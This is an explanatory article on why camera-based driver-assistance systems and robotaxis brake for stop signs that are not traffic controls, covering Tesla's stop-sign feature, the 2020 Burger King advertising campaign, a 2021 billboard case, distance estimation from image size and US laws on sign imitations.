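# Stop signs that are not traffic controls: false stops caused by billboards, advertising, vehicles and clothing

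## How a car recognises a stop sign and decides to brake

Many recent cars can detect a stop sign with a camera and brake for it while the driver only supervises. Robotaxis, which are self-driving passenger vehicles with no human driver responsible for the trip, must do this routinely. Both sometimes brake for stop signs that don't apply to them. Documented cases include stop signs in billboard pictures, on trucks and school buses, and on people's shirts, as well as a restaurant sign that looked like a stop sign. Drivers often call this phantom braking, meaning that the car slows for no apparent reason on the road.

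A car decides separately whether something is a stop sign and whether it must stop there, though the two decisions feel like a single thought to a human driver. Most of the false stops happen when the car detects a stop sign and wrongly concludes that it must stop for it.

### From the image to the brake

Recognition starts with the car's forward-facing cameras. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in the research survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, name the camera as the dominant sensor for traffic signs because signs are small and their meaning lies in colour and symbols. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar mostly add geometry, which can help to locate a sign but seldom to read it.

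A neural network called an object detector then searches each image, draws boxes around the objects it finds, and gives each box a class and a confidence score. For one frame, the output might be a box 40 pixels wide near the right-hand edge, the class "stop sign" and a score of 0.93. The score reflects how well that patch of the image fits what the network learned about stop signs in training, not whether the driver has to stop. The system passes detections above a set confidence threshold to the next stage and discards the rest.

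Once the detector has drawn a box around a sign in the image, the software has to work out where the sign is. The camera gives its direction, but the software has to estimate its distance, for instance from the sign's apparent size or from a map. It also has to track the sign across the many frames the camera captures each second, because the detector may find the sign in one frame and miss it in the next. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one object and lets the system drop anything that appears only for an instant, such as a reflection. It is much less useful against a billboard, which stays in place and grows steadily in the image as the car approaches, as a real sign does.

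The car must next determine whether the sign applies to its own lane and manoeuvre. Most of the clues are outside the box that the detector drew. They include the direction the sign faces, its distance from the kerb, the presence of a junction, a painted line across the lane and whatever the map records at that spot. Zhao and colleagues find that researchers have paid this step less attention than recognition. Most large collections of labelled traffic-sign images do not link each sign to a lane or a route. Some datasets do, such as OpenLane-V2, which records the lanes that traffic elements belong to, but Zhao and colleagues list tying signs to lanes and rules as work still to do.

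If the sign applies, the car needs a place to stop. The software uses the painted stop line if there is one, and otherwise has to infer a place from the edge of the junction or from the map. A stop sign in an advertisement may have neither a line nor a junction near it, so a car that obeys it may stop on open road.

The car brakes only after the software accepts the sign, and its stopping distance limits how long the software can wait. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a gentle 2 metres per second squared, that is 100 metres. If the software accepts the sign only when it is 40 metres away, the car has to slow at 5 metres per second squared, which passengers will feel as hard braking. Waiting gives the software a larger image of the sign and more time to track it, but makes the stop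 harsher if the sign is real. To stop smoothly, the car has to start braking while the sign is still small in the picture.

This chain describes a system built from separate modules, but not every car works that way. In an announcement reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla calls its software an "end-to-end driving network", meaning that one trained system handles everything from camera images to driving. Such a network may not have a separate relevance step that anyone could inspect. The two judgements are still useful for describing what went wrong, but an outsider watching the car brake may be unable to tell which of them failed.

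### Misread objects, obeyed pictures and signs for someone else

In 2020 some Teslas mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*. Teslarati (2020) gave the logo's shape as a likely but untested explanation. The scene contained no stop sign, so the detector assigned the wrong class. A detector that better distinguished the two shapes would remove the error.

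A detector that recognises a stop sign on a billboard or a shirt is doing what its makers trained it to do, since the picture does show a stop sign. The error occurs when the car obeys the sign. A better detector does not solve this problem, because one that recognises smaller or partly hidden stop signs may well detect more pictures of them too.

Other false stops involve real traffic signs that do not apply to the car at that place or time. A car on a main road may detect the stop sign that faces a side street. A school bus carries a stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, which applies only when the driver extends it. The car has to determine which lane a sign applies to and whether a stop arm is extended. Some cases fall between real traffic signs and pictures of them. A metal stop sign fixed to the back of a truck is a physical sign, but it does not control traffic.

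All of these are false positives on the road, because the car treats something as a stop sign governing its lane when it is not. A false negative is the opposite error, a failure to respond to a stop sign or stop command that does apply. Both are judged against a working stop sign, one that legally requires the driver in this lane to stop now. Researchers who test detectors often use these terms more narrowly. If a test scores only object boxes and classes, a detector can be marked correct for labelling the octagon on a shirt "stop sign", even though a car relying on it could then make a false stop. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a car will ignore pictured signs.

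Any rule that makes a car less likely to brake for false stop signs must avoid making it miss more real ones, because a missed stop can be fatal. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported on a Model 3 that ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The missed stop does not by itself show whether the system failed to recognise the sign or failed at a later step.

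### Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control

Much of the public record of false stops concerns Tesla, which released software in December 2019 that displayed traffic lights and stop signs on the car's touchscreen. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot stopped at a red traffic light and stop sign* (2020) describes a March 2020 video by the car reviewers Out of Spec Motoring, in which a Model 3 stopped by itself at a red light while the screen showed a red line in front of the car's icon. The reviewers noted that it also stopped for stop signs. In April 2020 Tesla began releasing the function as a beta called Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which worked with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance package. Owners in the early-access programme, who try out new software, had to pass what Electrek called a strong warning before they could activate it.

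The first version stopped far more often than the law required. According to Tesla's text, preserved in Teslascope's *Release Notes*, the car slowed for an intersection even when the light was green or switched off, and it stopped at the red line shown on the screen. To continue, the driver had to push down the gear selector or briefly press the accelerator. The car did the detecting but left much of the second judgement to the driver. In a passage of the notes that an owner copied into the forum thread *autosteer speed restricted after hw3 upgrade*, Tesla described the feature as "conservative" and said it would slow often at first and behave more naturally as the company learned from its fleet. Teslarati reported that two months after the release, a car could already follow another vehicle through a green light without the driver's confirmation.

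The feature is still in the current owner's manual and is still a beta. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, it runs alongside Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds speed and following distance, or Autosteer, which also keeps the car in its lane. It uses the forward cameras, GPS and map data. When it detects a light, a stop sign or certain road markings ahead, the touchscreen shows a message, the car slows, and a red line marks where the car will stop. A short press on the accelerator turns the line grey and lets the car continue.

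A Tesla driver can prevent a stop at a green light by giving permission early, but at a stop sign the car ignores any confirmation given before it has halted, because Tesla did not design it to pass a stop sign without stopping. This is sensible at a working sign, but the same rule presumably applies when the software has accepted a picture as a stop sign. The quick tap that works at a green light would then not prevent the stop, and the driver would have to override the car by actually accelerating, or cancel the system.

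According to the manual, the car does not stop for a traffic light that is off to one side or belongs to an adjacent lane, and shows it faded on the screen. Tesla describes no equivalent way of judging whether a stop sign is relevant, though the software may have one. The company warns that even its newest map data omits some lights and stop signs, and that the feature therefore relies heavily on the cameras. This means the car cannot safely dismiss a stop sign just because the map shows none at that spot, since it would ignore some real signs along with those on billboards.

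Tesla warns in the manual that the feature "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign", and that the car may then slow unexpectedly. It tells drivers to be ready to act at all times. Tesla doesn't say how often these errors happen or mention billboards, vehicles or clothing, so the warning shows little more than that the company knows of the general problem.

### What Tesla's software does in late 2026

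Tesla's more capable product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, turns at junctions and follows a route to a destination. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says the car stops at lights and stop signs "as necessary" and negotiates the intersection itself. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) covers a clip that Tesla shared in October 2026, in which an owner said his car set off from a stop sign, then braked in the middle of the junction for a driver who had run the sign on the crossing road. The article relies on the owner's account and dashcam footage that Tesla chose to promote, so it illustrates the behaviour but does not show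 how reliable it is.

With this system, the driver no longer approves each crossing, and the software makes both decisions. Tesla acknowledges that in rare cases the car may not slow, stop or resume properly for a stop sign or light, and suggests pressing the accelerator lightly to help. But in the European edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla warns that the car may ignore traffic controls and road signs while the driver is pressing the pedal. A driver who accelerates through a false stop may therefore have to watch for the next real sign without the system's help.

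Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving reached the first early-access owners on 21 November 2026, with a wide release planned for December. In the release notes, as Teslarati printed them, Tesla claims better detection of road signs but gives no figure for it and does not mention deciding which signs apply. Eleven days earlier, Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported study results in which Full Self-Driving misidentified road signs. Those results predate version 15's release to owners, so they don't show whether it is better.

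Owners' videos often show the car's touchscreen. A stop sign on the screen at the moment of braking is good evidence that the software detected one, but its absence is poor evidence that the software did not. Tesla notes that the display may leave out objects and signals that the system takes into account. Version 15 makes the screen even harder to interpret because it replaces the older display with a view that a model generates in real time.

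### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes but must be supervised by a human. The industry usually rates automation from Level 0, which is none, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* places Tesla's system at Level 2, where the person in the driver's seat is ultimately the one driving. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* states that the software does not make the car autonomous, and the European edition adds that it may not always follow traffic rules and traffic controls.

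Robotaxis such as those run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are usually Level 4, which means they drive without a human driver but only in areas and conditions their operator has chosen. Nobody on board is responsible for noticing that a stop sign is on a billboard. If the car stops for the sign, the software or the operator's remote staff must correct the mistake.

Whether a driver is supervising the car affects what a recorded case can prove. A supervising driver often presses the accelerator within a second or two of the car slowing unexpectedly, so no one can know whether the car would have stopped completely or corrected itself. With no driver to intervene, a robotaxi's mistake continues until the car stops or corrects itself. But a robotaxi may have lidar and detailed maps that a privately owned car lacks, so an error by one doesn't prove that the other would make it.

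Tesla's supervised and driverless cars share much of their technology. Teslarati reports that the company's Model Y Robotaxis run in eight cities. According to the version 15 notes, Full Self-Driving, the Robotaxi and Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus share a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a form the rest can use. A weakness in how that encoder represents signs could therefore affect both kinds of car.

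## The Burger King sign and the 2020 "Autopilot Whopper" campaign

Soon after Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in April 2020, a Model 3 owner posted a video of his car slowing for a roadside Burger King sign. On 23 June, Burger King released an advertisement that used part of the video, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign* (2020). Most accounts describe the advertisement rather than the original video, which makes it harder to separate the car's behavior from the advertiser's portrayal of it.

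### The driver's video

The driver films from inside the car and comments on what the touchscreen shows; Fox News (2020) transcribed his words. Coming over a hill, he predicts that the car will try to stop for a Burger King sign further down, so he has presumably seen it happen there before. He then reads out the message "Stopping for traffic control". A little later he says the car is still slowing and still mistaking the restaurant sign for a stop sign, "over and over again".

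The message he reads out does not name a stop sign. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), a field study of the feature, describes the car responding to a red traffic light the same way as to a stop sign. The driver concluded that the software had seen a stop sign, and the restaurant sign is the obvious candidate. But the feature, at least in its current form, also uses GPS and map data, and a junction wrongly recorded on the map would also make a car slow at the same spot every time. A second Burger King sign with the same effect would have confirmed that the sign was the cause, but no report describes one.

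Accounts also differ on whether the car stopped. Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot Appears in Clever Burger King Commercial* (2020) says the car slowed to a stop, and *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022), a security paper from Ben-Gurion University, repeats that version. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) says the car began to slow on a 40-mph road and then carried on. The driver's recorded words fit the second version better, since he mentions slowing but never stopping. Business Insider says the car carried on because it detected that there was no stop sign, but the driver may equally have pressed the accelerator.

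### A one-day offer of free burgers

The advertising agency Publicis Latvia created the campaign and called it "Autopilot Whopper", after the chain's best-known burger. *Burger King's Latest Ad Reveals Smart Cars Have The Wits To Stop* (Sofia, 2020) also credits MullenLowe US. The 47-second advertisement combined the driver's footage with the slogan "Smart cars are smart enough to brake for a Whopper" and the line "Artificial intelligence knows what you crave".

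The offer ran from 9:00 a.m. to 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 23 June, or until the coupons ran out. Under the conditions quoted by Gizmodo Australia, a customer had to share a picture or video of a "smart car" outside a Burger King restaurant on Twitter or Facebook, with the hashtags #autopilotwhopper and #freewhopper. Burger King would then send a code for a free Whopper within 24 hours, limited to one per account. The terms did not require a Tesla, and Gizmodo Australia suggested that owners of General Motors cars with the Super Cruise driver assistance system could probably have claimed a burger too.

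Electrek reported that some of Burger King's videos drew more than a million views. In its entry for the 2021 Cannes Lions advertising awards, the agency estimated that over 10 million people had read or heard about the promotion within a week, and it expected at least 100 million impressions worldwide (Cannes Lions, 2021). The agency based these figures on the size of the outlets that covered the story, and it was trying to impress the awards jury. The entry does not give the number of burgers claimed or any effect on sales.

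The plan could work with few participants. The agency described its main target as early adopters of new technology, but wrote that its "PR bet" was on a much wider audience of car enthusiasts, who would spread the story through motoring and electric-car sites. Those sites could build a story around the owner's video, and the free burger gave them a reason to run it.

### Claims that go beyond the video

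The agency wrote in its Cannes entry that "some autonomous cars" had confused Burger King signs with stop signs in May 2020, and that it had built the campaign from drivers' footage of Teslas stopping near the chain's restaurants. But press reports trace the error to one owner's video, and the car in it was not autonomous. In its own press release, which LBB's *Burger King Whopper Becomes First Burger Officially Craved by AI* (2021) carried, the agency described the campaign as a response to "a single Tesla bug", which could mean one fault in many cars.

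The advertisement is also poor evidence of what the touchscreen displayed. Gizmodo Australia noticed that someone seemed to have altered the map on the screen, probably to remove Tesla's branding and hide the location. Tesla North described a Burger King sign "integrated into the maps". If the editors added that sign, it is not evidence of what the software had detected. The driver's commentary is better evidence, though an advertiser chose which parts to keep.

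The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) treated the episode with suspicion. It told the story on the condition that "a campaign from Burger King is to be believed", and introduced the advertisement as showing what "supposedly happened". The caution was reasonable because Burger King stood to gain from the story. However, Business Insider traced the footage to a video that an owner had already posted, so the chain probably did not invent the incident. The car's steering wheel, which is missing the top of its rim, also suggests that the scene was not staged. Electrek identified the wheel as a rare aftermarket part and was surprised to see it in an advertisement, and an agency staging the scene would have had little reason to choose it. The owner may still have been wrong about why his car slowed.

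The Next Web also reported that Tesla's release notes warned of trouble until the system learned to tell real stop signs from look-alikes. The passage that Teslarati printed from the notes contains only a general warning that the feature would be conservative at first. It does not mention look-alikes, so it is not an admission of this fault.

### Why a restaurant sign can score as a stop sign

A typical object detector has a fixed list of classes. For each box it draws, it computes a number for every class and one for "background", which covers everything else. It then converts these numbers into scores that add up to one. If *z*ₖ is the number for class *k*, the score for that class is e^*z*ₖ divided by the sum of e^*z*ⱼ over all classes *j*, including background.

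Suppose that a network gives a box around a restaurant sign 4 for "stop sign", 2 for "background" and 0 for "speed limit". The stop-sign score is then 0.87, which means that "stop sign" fits much better than the other options, not that the image looks 87 per cent like a stop sign. "Restaurant sign" is not an option, so the correct answer is "background". But the network learned what counts as background from the images its makers collected, and if few of them contained Burger King signs, it may not have learned to put this one there. Engineers can correct this by adding many such signs to the training images, labelled as not being stop signs. If that raised the background number from 2 to 5, the stop-sign score would fall to 0.27, which a confidence threshold of 0.5 would reject. Some detectors score each class separately, but they too learn only the distinctions that their training images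 contain.

The network learns for itself which features identify a stop sign, probably colour, outline and lettering. Sofia describes the Burger King sign as having huge white letters on a red background, and HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* calls such signs circular. A circle and an octagon are hard to tell apart at a distance. If both are 20 pixels wide, the octagon covers only about 17 pixels more, or roughly two at each corner. At that size the letters are just pale marks, and the car cannot wait for a much larger image if it is to brake gently.

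MotorBiscuit, however, called the sign "not even vaguely similar" to any road sign. Burger King's usual logo at the time had red letters between two orange bun halves, so the colours may have matched less closely than Sofia's description suggests. But human judgments of resemblance are a poor guide to what a network will confuse, because it may rely on features that people would not notice and ignore ones they find obvious.

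Tests of other makers' systems show that sign recognition can accept images that only loosely resemble real signs. The Gizmodo writer drew a sign reading "SLOP" with a marker pen, and a Mazda's sign recognition accepted it as a stop sign. Nassi and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not brake. They projected traffic signs onto a screen, first in their true colours and then in colours that no real sign uses, and drove towards them at about 25 km/h. The camera accepted every sign whatever its colour, and they concluded that it classified signs by shape. They also fixed a lottery advertisement to the back of a car, and the camera read one of the winning numbers, a 50 in the original artwork, as a 50 km/h speed limit. These results are a reason not to assume that red was decisive in the Burger King case, though they do not show which features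 Tesla's network used.

Tesla's efforts to detect more real stop signs may have contributed to the mistake. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises a February 2020 talk about this work by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. The detector had trouble with signs partly hidden by leaves, so his team trained a model to look for such signs and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of similar images for training. A network trained to recognise a stop sign with half its outline covered can't rely on seeing eight clean edges and four legible letters, so it may also mistake more look-alikes for stop signs unless its developers collect images of those just as diligently.

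Tesla published no diagnosis, so how far any of this applies to the Model 3 in the video can only be inferred. The most likely cause is the resemblance between the Burger King sign and a stop sign. How much colour, outline or lettering contributed is a guess, as is any effect of the training on hidden signs.

### Did the promotion encourage drivers to reproduce the fault?

The Next Web called the giveaway irresponsible. It read the offer as requiring drivers to document their Tesla slowing down at a restaurant because of the fault, which meant taking their hands off the wheel and using a phone while driving. It acknowledged that a passenger could film instead, but noted that the offer was for only one burger. Deliberately letting a car brake for no reason on a public road is also dangerous because the driver behind does not expect it.

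The published terms required only a photograph of the car outside a restaurant, so a driver could qualify without switching on driver assistance. HotHardware pointed out that the car could just be parked there, whether or not Autopilot had malfunctioned. Simanaitis Says (2020), a blog that drew on a report in *Automotive News*, likewise described the offer as open to anyone who posted a picture of their Tesla at a Burger King.

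The advertisement itself is harder to defend, because someone who watched it without reading the conditions could easily have thought that the car had to make the error. It showed a driver letting the car slow for the sign and, according to Teslarati, ended with the invitation "Turn on the Autopilot and stop at Burger King". Even the agency, in its Cannes entry, described the giveaway as being for any smart-car owner "who has the same problem". Electrek also took the campaign as encouragement to post the same mistake.

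Little evidence suggests that anyone tried to recreate the fault. Electrek found that several Tesla owners had posted pictures with the hashtags, but none had recreated it. This was one outlet's check of public posts, and it would have missed anyone who tried and failed. Still, it suggests that the practical risk was small despite the advertisement's invitation.

### Tesla's response and later look-alikes

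Electrek, Fox News, Gizmodo Australia and The Next Web covered the campaign without quoting any response from Tesla. A year later, Business Insider wrote that Tesla had fixed the Burger King bug in a software update, but it gave no source. According to the article's headline, Teslas were still being fooled by Burger King signs, but the only case it described was the one from 2020. No later report of a Tesla slowing for a Burger King sign has surfaced. That is consistent with a fix, but owners may also have stopped posting about such incidents.

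Teslas later mistook other objects for traffic lights. In October 2020 a Model 3 mistook the red lettering on a petrol station's flag for a red light, as Schrader (2020) reported in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, based on a video that an owner had posted on Reddit. In July 2021 another owner filmed his car repeatedly mistaking a low, yellow moon for a yellow light on a highway, and a second owner replied with a video of the same error. Business Insider also reported that owners had seen their cars mistake the sun for a red light.

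The moon should be easier to rule out than a restaurant sign, because it stays the same size in the image as the car drives. A Burger King sign grows as the car approaches, like a stop sign, so the software has to tell the two apart by their appearance or by where they stand.

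## A billboard with a picture of a stop sign, 2021

Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road that had no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard there with a reminder to stop for school buses and a large picture of a stop sign. He posted about it on Twitter on 14 April 2021. Unlike the Burger King sign, the billboard did show a stop sign, so the detector was right, and the car's mistake was to treat the picture as a real sign.

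### Weedman's drives past the billboard

Weedman addressed his post to Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy and called the billboard "a fun edge case", meaning an unusual situation that developers may not have prepared for. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reproduces the post and describes a follow-up video in which the car, on Autopilot, slows from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road. A Taiwanese blog post, *Tesla 自動駕駛無故自動煞停讓人怕爆*, adds that he had gone back to test the spot and made sure no car was following. Weedman let the car finish braking, so his video shows that it would stop completely, which the Burger King footage left unclear.

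KnowTechie's *Tesla’s Autopilot is apparently getting confused by a billboard* puts the billboard tens of feet above the road. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* says it was unlit and showed the stop sign next to a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall. Jason Torchinsky, who wrote the Jalopnik article, was impressed that the car could recognise the picture at all, but thought that almost no human would have taken it for a real sign. Tesla had good reason to want a detector that recognises stop signs in unusual places. As *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* points out, construction workers wave stop signs and school buses carry them, so a detector that accepted only signs on roadside posts would miss some that drivers must obey.

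The evidence that the billboard caused the braking is good but incomplete. Business Insider reported that the car always stopped at the same spot, which a mistake in the map could also explain. The Taiwanese post suggests that a real junction with a right turn beyond the billboard contributed to the car's decision. If so, the car was responding to two consistent cues, the pictured stop sign and the junction just past it. A side road alone should not make the car stop, so the picture remains the most likely cause. Another drive after the poster had changed would have tested this, but Jalopnik and Futurism do not describe one or mention whether the touchscreen showed a stop sign.

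The accounts also differ on which software was involved. Jalopnik and Futurism call it Autopilot, while the Taiwanese post calls it Full Self-Driving. Business Insider mentions the case in discussing Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which is the most likely of the three.

### Judging distance from apparent size

A large sign far away can look exactly like a small one nearby. If a sign is *W* metres wide and *d* metres away, its width in the image is *fW*/*d* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Doubling both the width and the distance leaves the image unchanged.

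Suppose the stop sign on a billboard is 3 m wide and 120 m away, and a real one is 0.75 m wide and 30 m away. These dimensions are illustrative, because the reports on Weedman's billboard don't give the printed sign's size or its distance from the car. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, both signs are 50 pixels wide. Their height in the image may not distinguish them either, because it is also the same if the printed sign is four times as far above the camera as the real one.

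Software that treated every stop sign as 0.75 m wide would place the printed one 30 m ahead. To stop within 30 m from 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car has to slow at about 4.1 m/s², roughly twice the gentle rate in the earlier example. That might be why Weedman's car seemed to slam on its brakes, but this is a guess, since Tesla has not explained how the software estimated the distance.

The two signs no longer look alike once the car moves. After one second, the car is 15.6 m closer to both signs, having covered half the distance to the real sign but only about an eighth of the distance to the billboard.

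| | Real sign | Oversized picture | Life-size picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual width | 0.75 m | 3 m | 0.75 m |
| Distance at first | 30 m | 120 m | 30 m |
| Width in the image at first | 50 pixels | 50 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Distance one second later | 14.4 m | 104.4 m | 14.4 m |
| Width in the image one second later | 104 pixels | 57 pixels | 104 pixels |
| Growth | 2.1 times | 1.15 times | 2.1 times |

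The car can use this growth to calculate the distance without assuming the sign's size. If it has travelled *s* metres and the sign has become *g* times as wide in the image, the sign was originally *sg*/(*g* − 1) metres away. For the billboard, that is 15.6 × 1.15 / 0.15, or about 120 m. A sign that far away and 50 pixels wide must be 3 m across. No ordinary stop sign is that big, so the software could reject it.

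But a car that correctly measures a stop sign as 3 m wide will still brake unless its software also treats that size as suspicious. Measuring size doesn't help with a life-size picture, which appears as wide as a real sign at every distance and grows at the same rate as the car approaches. The car needs another clue to reject that picture, such as the panel around it.

Growth is also harder to measure from far away. A gentle stop from 35 mph takes 61 m, so the car should have decided whether to stop by then. At 120 m, a real sign is only 12.5 pixels wide in the same camera, and it gains about two pixels in the next second. A 3 m picture that starts at the same apparent size, 480 m away, gains less than half a pixel. An error of a pixel or two in the detector's box could hide the difference. At this speed the car has time to wait, because it doesn't have to brake for nearly four seconds, and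 by then the real sign is about 25 pixels wide and the picture about 14. At 65 mph a gentle stop takes about 210 m, and at that distance the real sign is only 7 pixels wide.

### Early stops at larger stop signs

Some owners' Teslas stopped too early at real stop signs, which is some evidence that the cars relied on apparent size. In *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs*, Stumpf (2022) describes an owner, known on Twitter as Cowcumber, whose car stopped well short of the junction on particular exit ramps while using a test version of Full Self-Driving. The owner suspected that the signs there were bigger and measured them. Many were just over 48 inches tall, while those in the owner's neighbourhood were 30 inches.

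Cowcumber asked whether the software was interpreting "60 percent larger" as "60 percent closer". The effect would be somewhat smaller, because a sign 1.6 times the expected size would appear to be at 1/1.6 of its real distance, or 37.5 per cent closer. Software designed for a 30-inch sign would estimate that a 48-inch sign 40 m away was at 25 m. If it were set to stop 5 m before the sign, it would stop 8 m before it. That 3 m error would be enough to leave a driver short of the junction and unable to see along the crossing road. Stumpf reports that some owners had to creep forward or take over.

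A second owner, Omar Qazi, had noticed something similar on a street with what he called giant stop signs. In an August 2022 video, he said his car used to stop a little too early there because of their size. During the same drive, the car had trouble locating a stop sign and eventually placed it between two parked cars, several feet before the intersection. The sign was much closer to the intersection, near the crosswalk.

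Neither owner isolated the effect of size. An exit ramp differs from a neighbourhood street in its layout and approach speed, and perhaps in how far the sign stands from the place where drivers should stop. Other people said that the software located signs by timing and that their size made no difference. Stumpf could not ask Tesla, which had dissolved its press department. A better test would put signs of both sizes on the same post in turn and measure where the car stopped each time.

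The size explanation is still plausible because it predicts the direction of the error. Misjudging a sign's size would also be easy on American roads, where official stop signs come in several sizes. *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023), a chapter of the Federal Highway Administration's national manual on traffic signs, lists widths of 30 inches for single-lane conventional roads, 36 inches for multi-lane roads and expressways, and 48 inches for oversized signs. Software that assumed a single width would misjudge the location of many real signs, and a size limit meant to catch oversized pictures would have to allow for the 48-inch signs.

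The owners' reports are weaker evidence about Weedman's car because they concern different software, more than a year later, and every sign in them was real. Those cars needed to stop but did so in the wrong place. If Tesla's software had the same fault in 2021, it could explain where and how sharply Weedman's car braked, but not why it treated a picture as a real sign.

### Do American laws allow stop signs on billboards?

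The Taiwanese post raised the question of whether any law covered traffic signs in advertisements. Several laws in the United States do. The federal rule, section 750.108 in the *Highway Beautification* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars any sign that "imitates or resembles any official traffic sign, signal or device", or that appears to direct traffic.

The section is part of the standards for states that joined a 1958 programme to control advertising, and it covers only land within 660 feet of the right-of-way along certain stretches of Interstate highway. Weedman's car was travelling at 35 mph on a road with an ordinary right turn, so the rule probably did not apply there. The manual chapter *Provisions Applicable to Traffic Control Devices in General* encourages states to adopt the same restriction in their own laws or policies, which would be unnecessary if the federal rule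 already covered every road.

Even beside an Interstate, the poster's legality would depend largely on who put it up. Section 750.108 applies to businesses' signs on their own premises, and to many advertisements and travellers' information signs elsewhere. It does not restrict the separate class of official notices that public agencies put up as part of their legal duties, so a police department's own safety sign might be lawful where a company's identical one was not. However, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires agencies to display each standard sign only for its prescribed purpose, and it's unclear whether that covers a picture of a sign.

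Federal standards also allow public service signs of up to 32 square feet (about 3 square metres) on school-bus shelters. A panel that size could easily hold a life-size picture of a stop sign, and the definition of these signs does not ban resembling one. Such a picture could be harder for a car to reject than Weedman's billboard, because it would stand close to the road and appear to grow as the car approached, just as a real sign does.

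California's law is much broader. Under section 21465 of the California Vehicle Code, nobody may display a sign that imitates or resembles an official traffic control device in view of any highway. Prohibited signs are a public nuisance under section 21467, and the state transport department, the highway patrol and local authorities may remove them without notice.

It is not obvious whether a safety poster "resembles" a stop sign. Weedman's billboard as a whole, with its police officer and its message about school buses, did not look like one, but the picture of a stop sign on it did. The federal definition of a sign includes a "figure", "painting" or "drawing", which supports treating the picture as a sign in its own right. California's section 21465 contains no definition that would settle the question.

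The state's separate rules on outdoor advertising come closer to an answer. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars displays visible from a highway that people are likely to take as a traffic warning, such as those that use the word "stop". A regulation under that law in the California Code of Regulations prohibits any display that contains an official highway sign, an imitation of one, or words that amount to a command to traffic. This covers a picture that is only part of an advertisement, so a private school-bus poster with a stop sign on it would probably be unlawful in California, even if it fooled no human driver. This is an interpretation of the rules, not a court decision, and the reports do not place Weedman's billboard in California.

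Washington State law also appears to prohibit putting up signs that look like real ones, whether or not anyone meant to mislead drivers. Doug Dahl, who writes a traffic column for the *Bainbridge Review*, reached that conclusion about a sign that looked official from a distance but clearly wasn't from close up. A car that must start braking early has to identify signs from the distance at which this one looked official.

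FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023), part of the American rules on traffic signs, now includes driving automation systems among the vehicle operators that signs can address. Highway agencies could cite this as a reason to treat a machine's misidentification of an advertisement as a traffic problem, but the advertising rules do not mention machines.

### Machine-readable codes on real signs

Weedman expected Tesla to solve the problem with more training. Torchinsky agreed that the company could probably teach its cars to recognise a stop sign on a billboard, but saw a danger in telling them to ignore it. A real stop sign may stand in front of a billboard and look like part of the advertisement from the car. A car that ignored the real sign could drive through a junction without stopping.

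Motion can also help to separate these cases. As the car approaches, a picture grows in the camera image at the same rate as the billboard around it, while a real sign in front of the billboard grows faster. After one second at 35 mph, a real sign that started 30 m away appears 2.1 times as large, while a billboard that started 120 m away appears 1.15 times as large. But if the sign starts 60 m away and the billboard is only 5 m behind it, the factors are 1.35 and 1.32, which are hard to distinguish in small, noisy images.

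Torchinsky suggested adding something like a QR code to real stop signs so that a car could confirm they were genuine. This could also protect against malicious fakes, which he thought would remain a risk even if Tesla trained its cars to deal with billboards. He did not work out a design, and making a practical one would be difficult.

A car would have to read the code early enough to use it. The smallest ordinary QR code is 21 squares wide, and a camera needs roughly two pixels per square, so the code must be about 42 pixels across in the image. With the illustrative camera used above, a code 20 cm wide appears that large only when the car is within 9.5 m. For the car to read it from 61 m, in time for a gentle stop, the code would have to be about 1.3 m wide, wider than even an oversized stop sign. A car could read a code with fewer, larger squares from farther away, but the code would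 hold less information.

The code would need to hold quite a lot of information to be secure. Anyone who photographed a stop sign for an advertisement would also copy its code, so the code would have to include the sign's location and the direction it faces. The car could then compare these with its own position and reject a copy on a billboard elsewhere. To stop people making up codes with false locations, the highway agency would also have to add a digital signature, a string of data that only the agency can produce but any car can check. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, more than the 17 bytes that the smallest QR code can hold.

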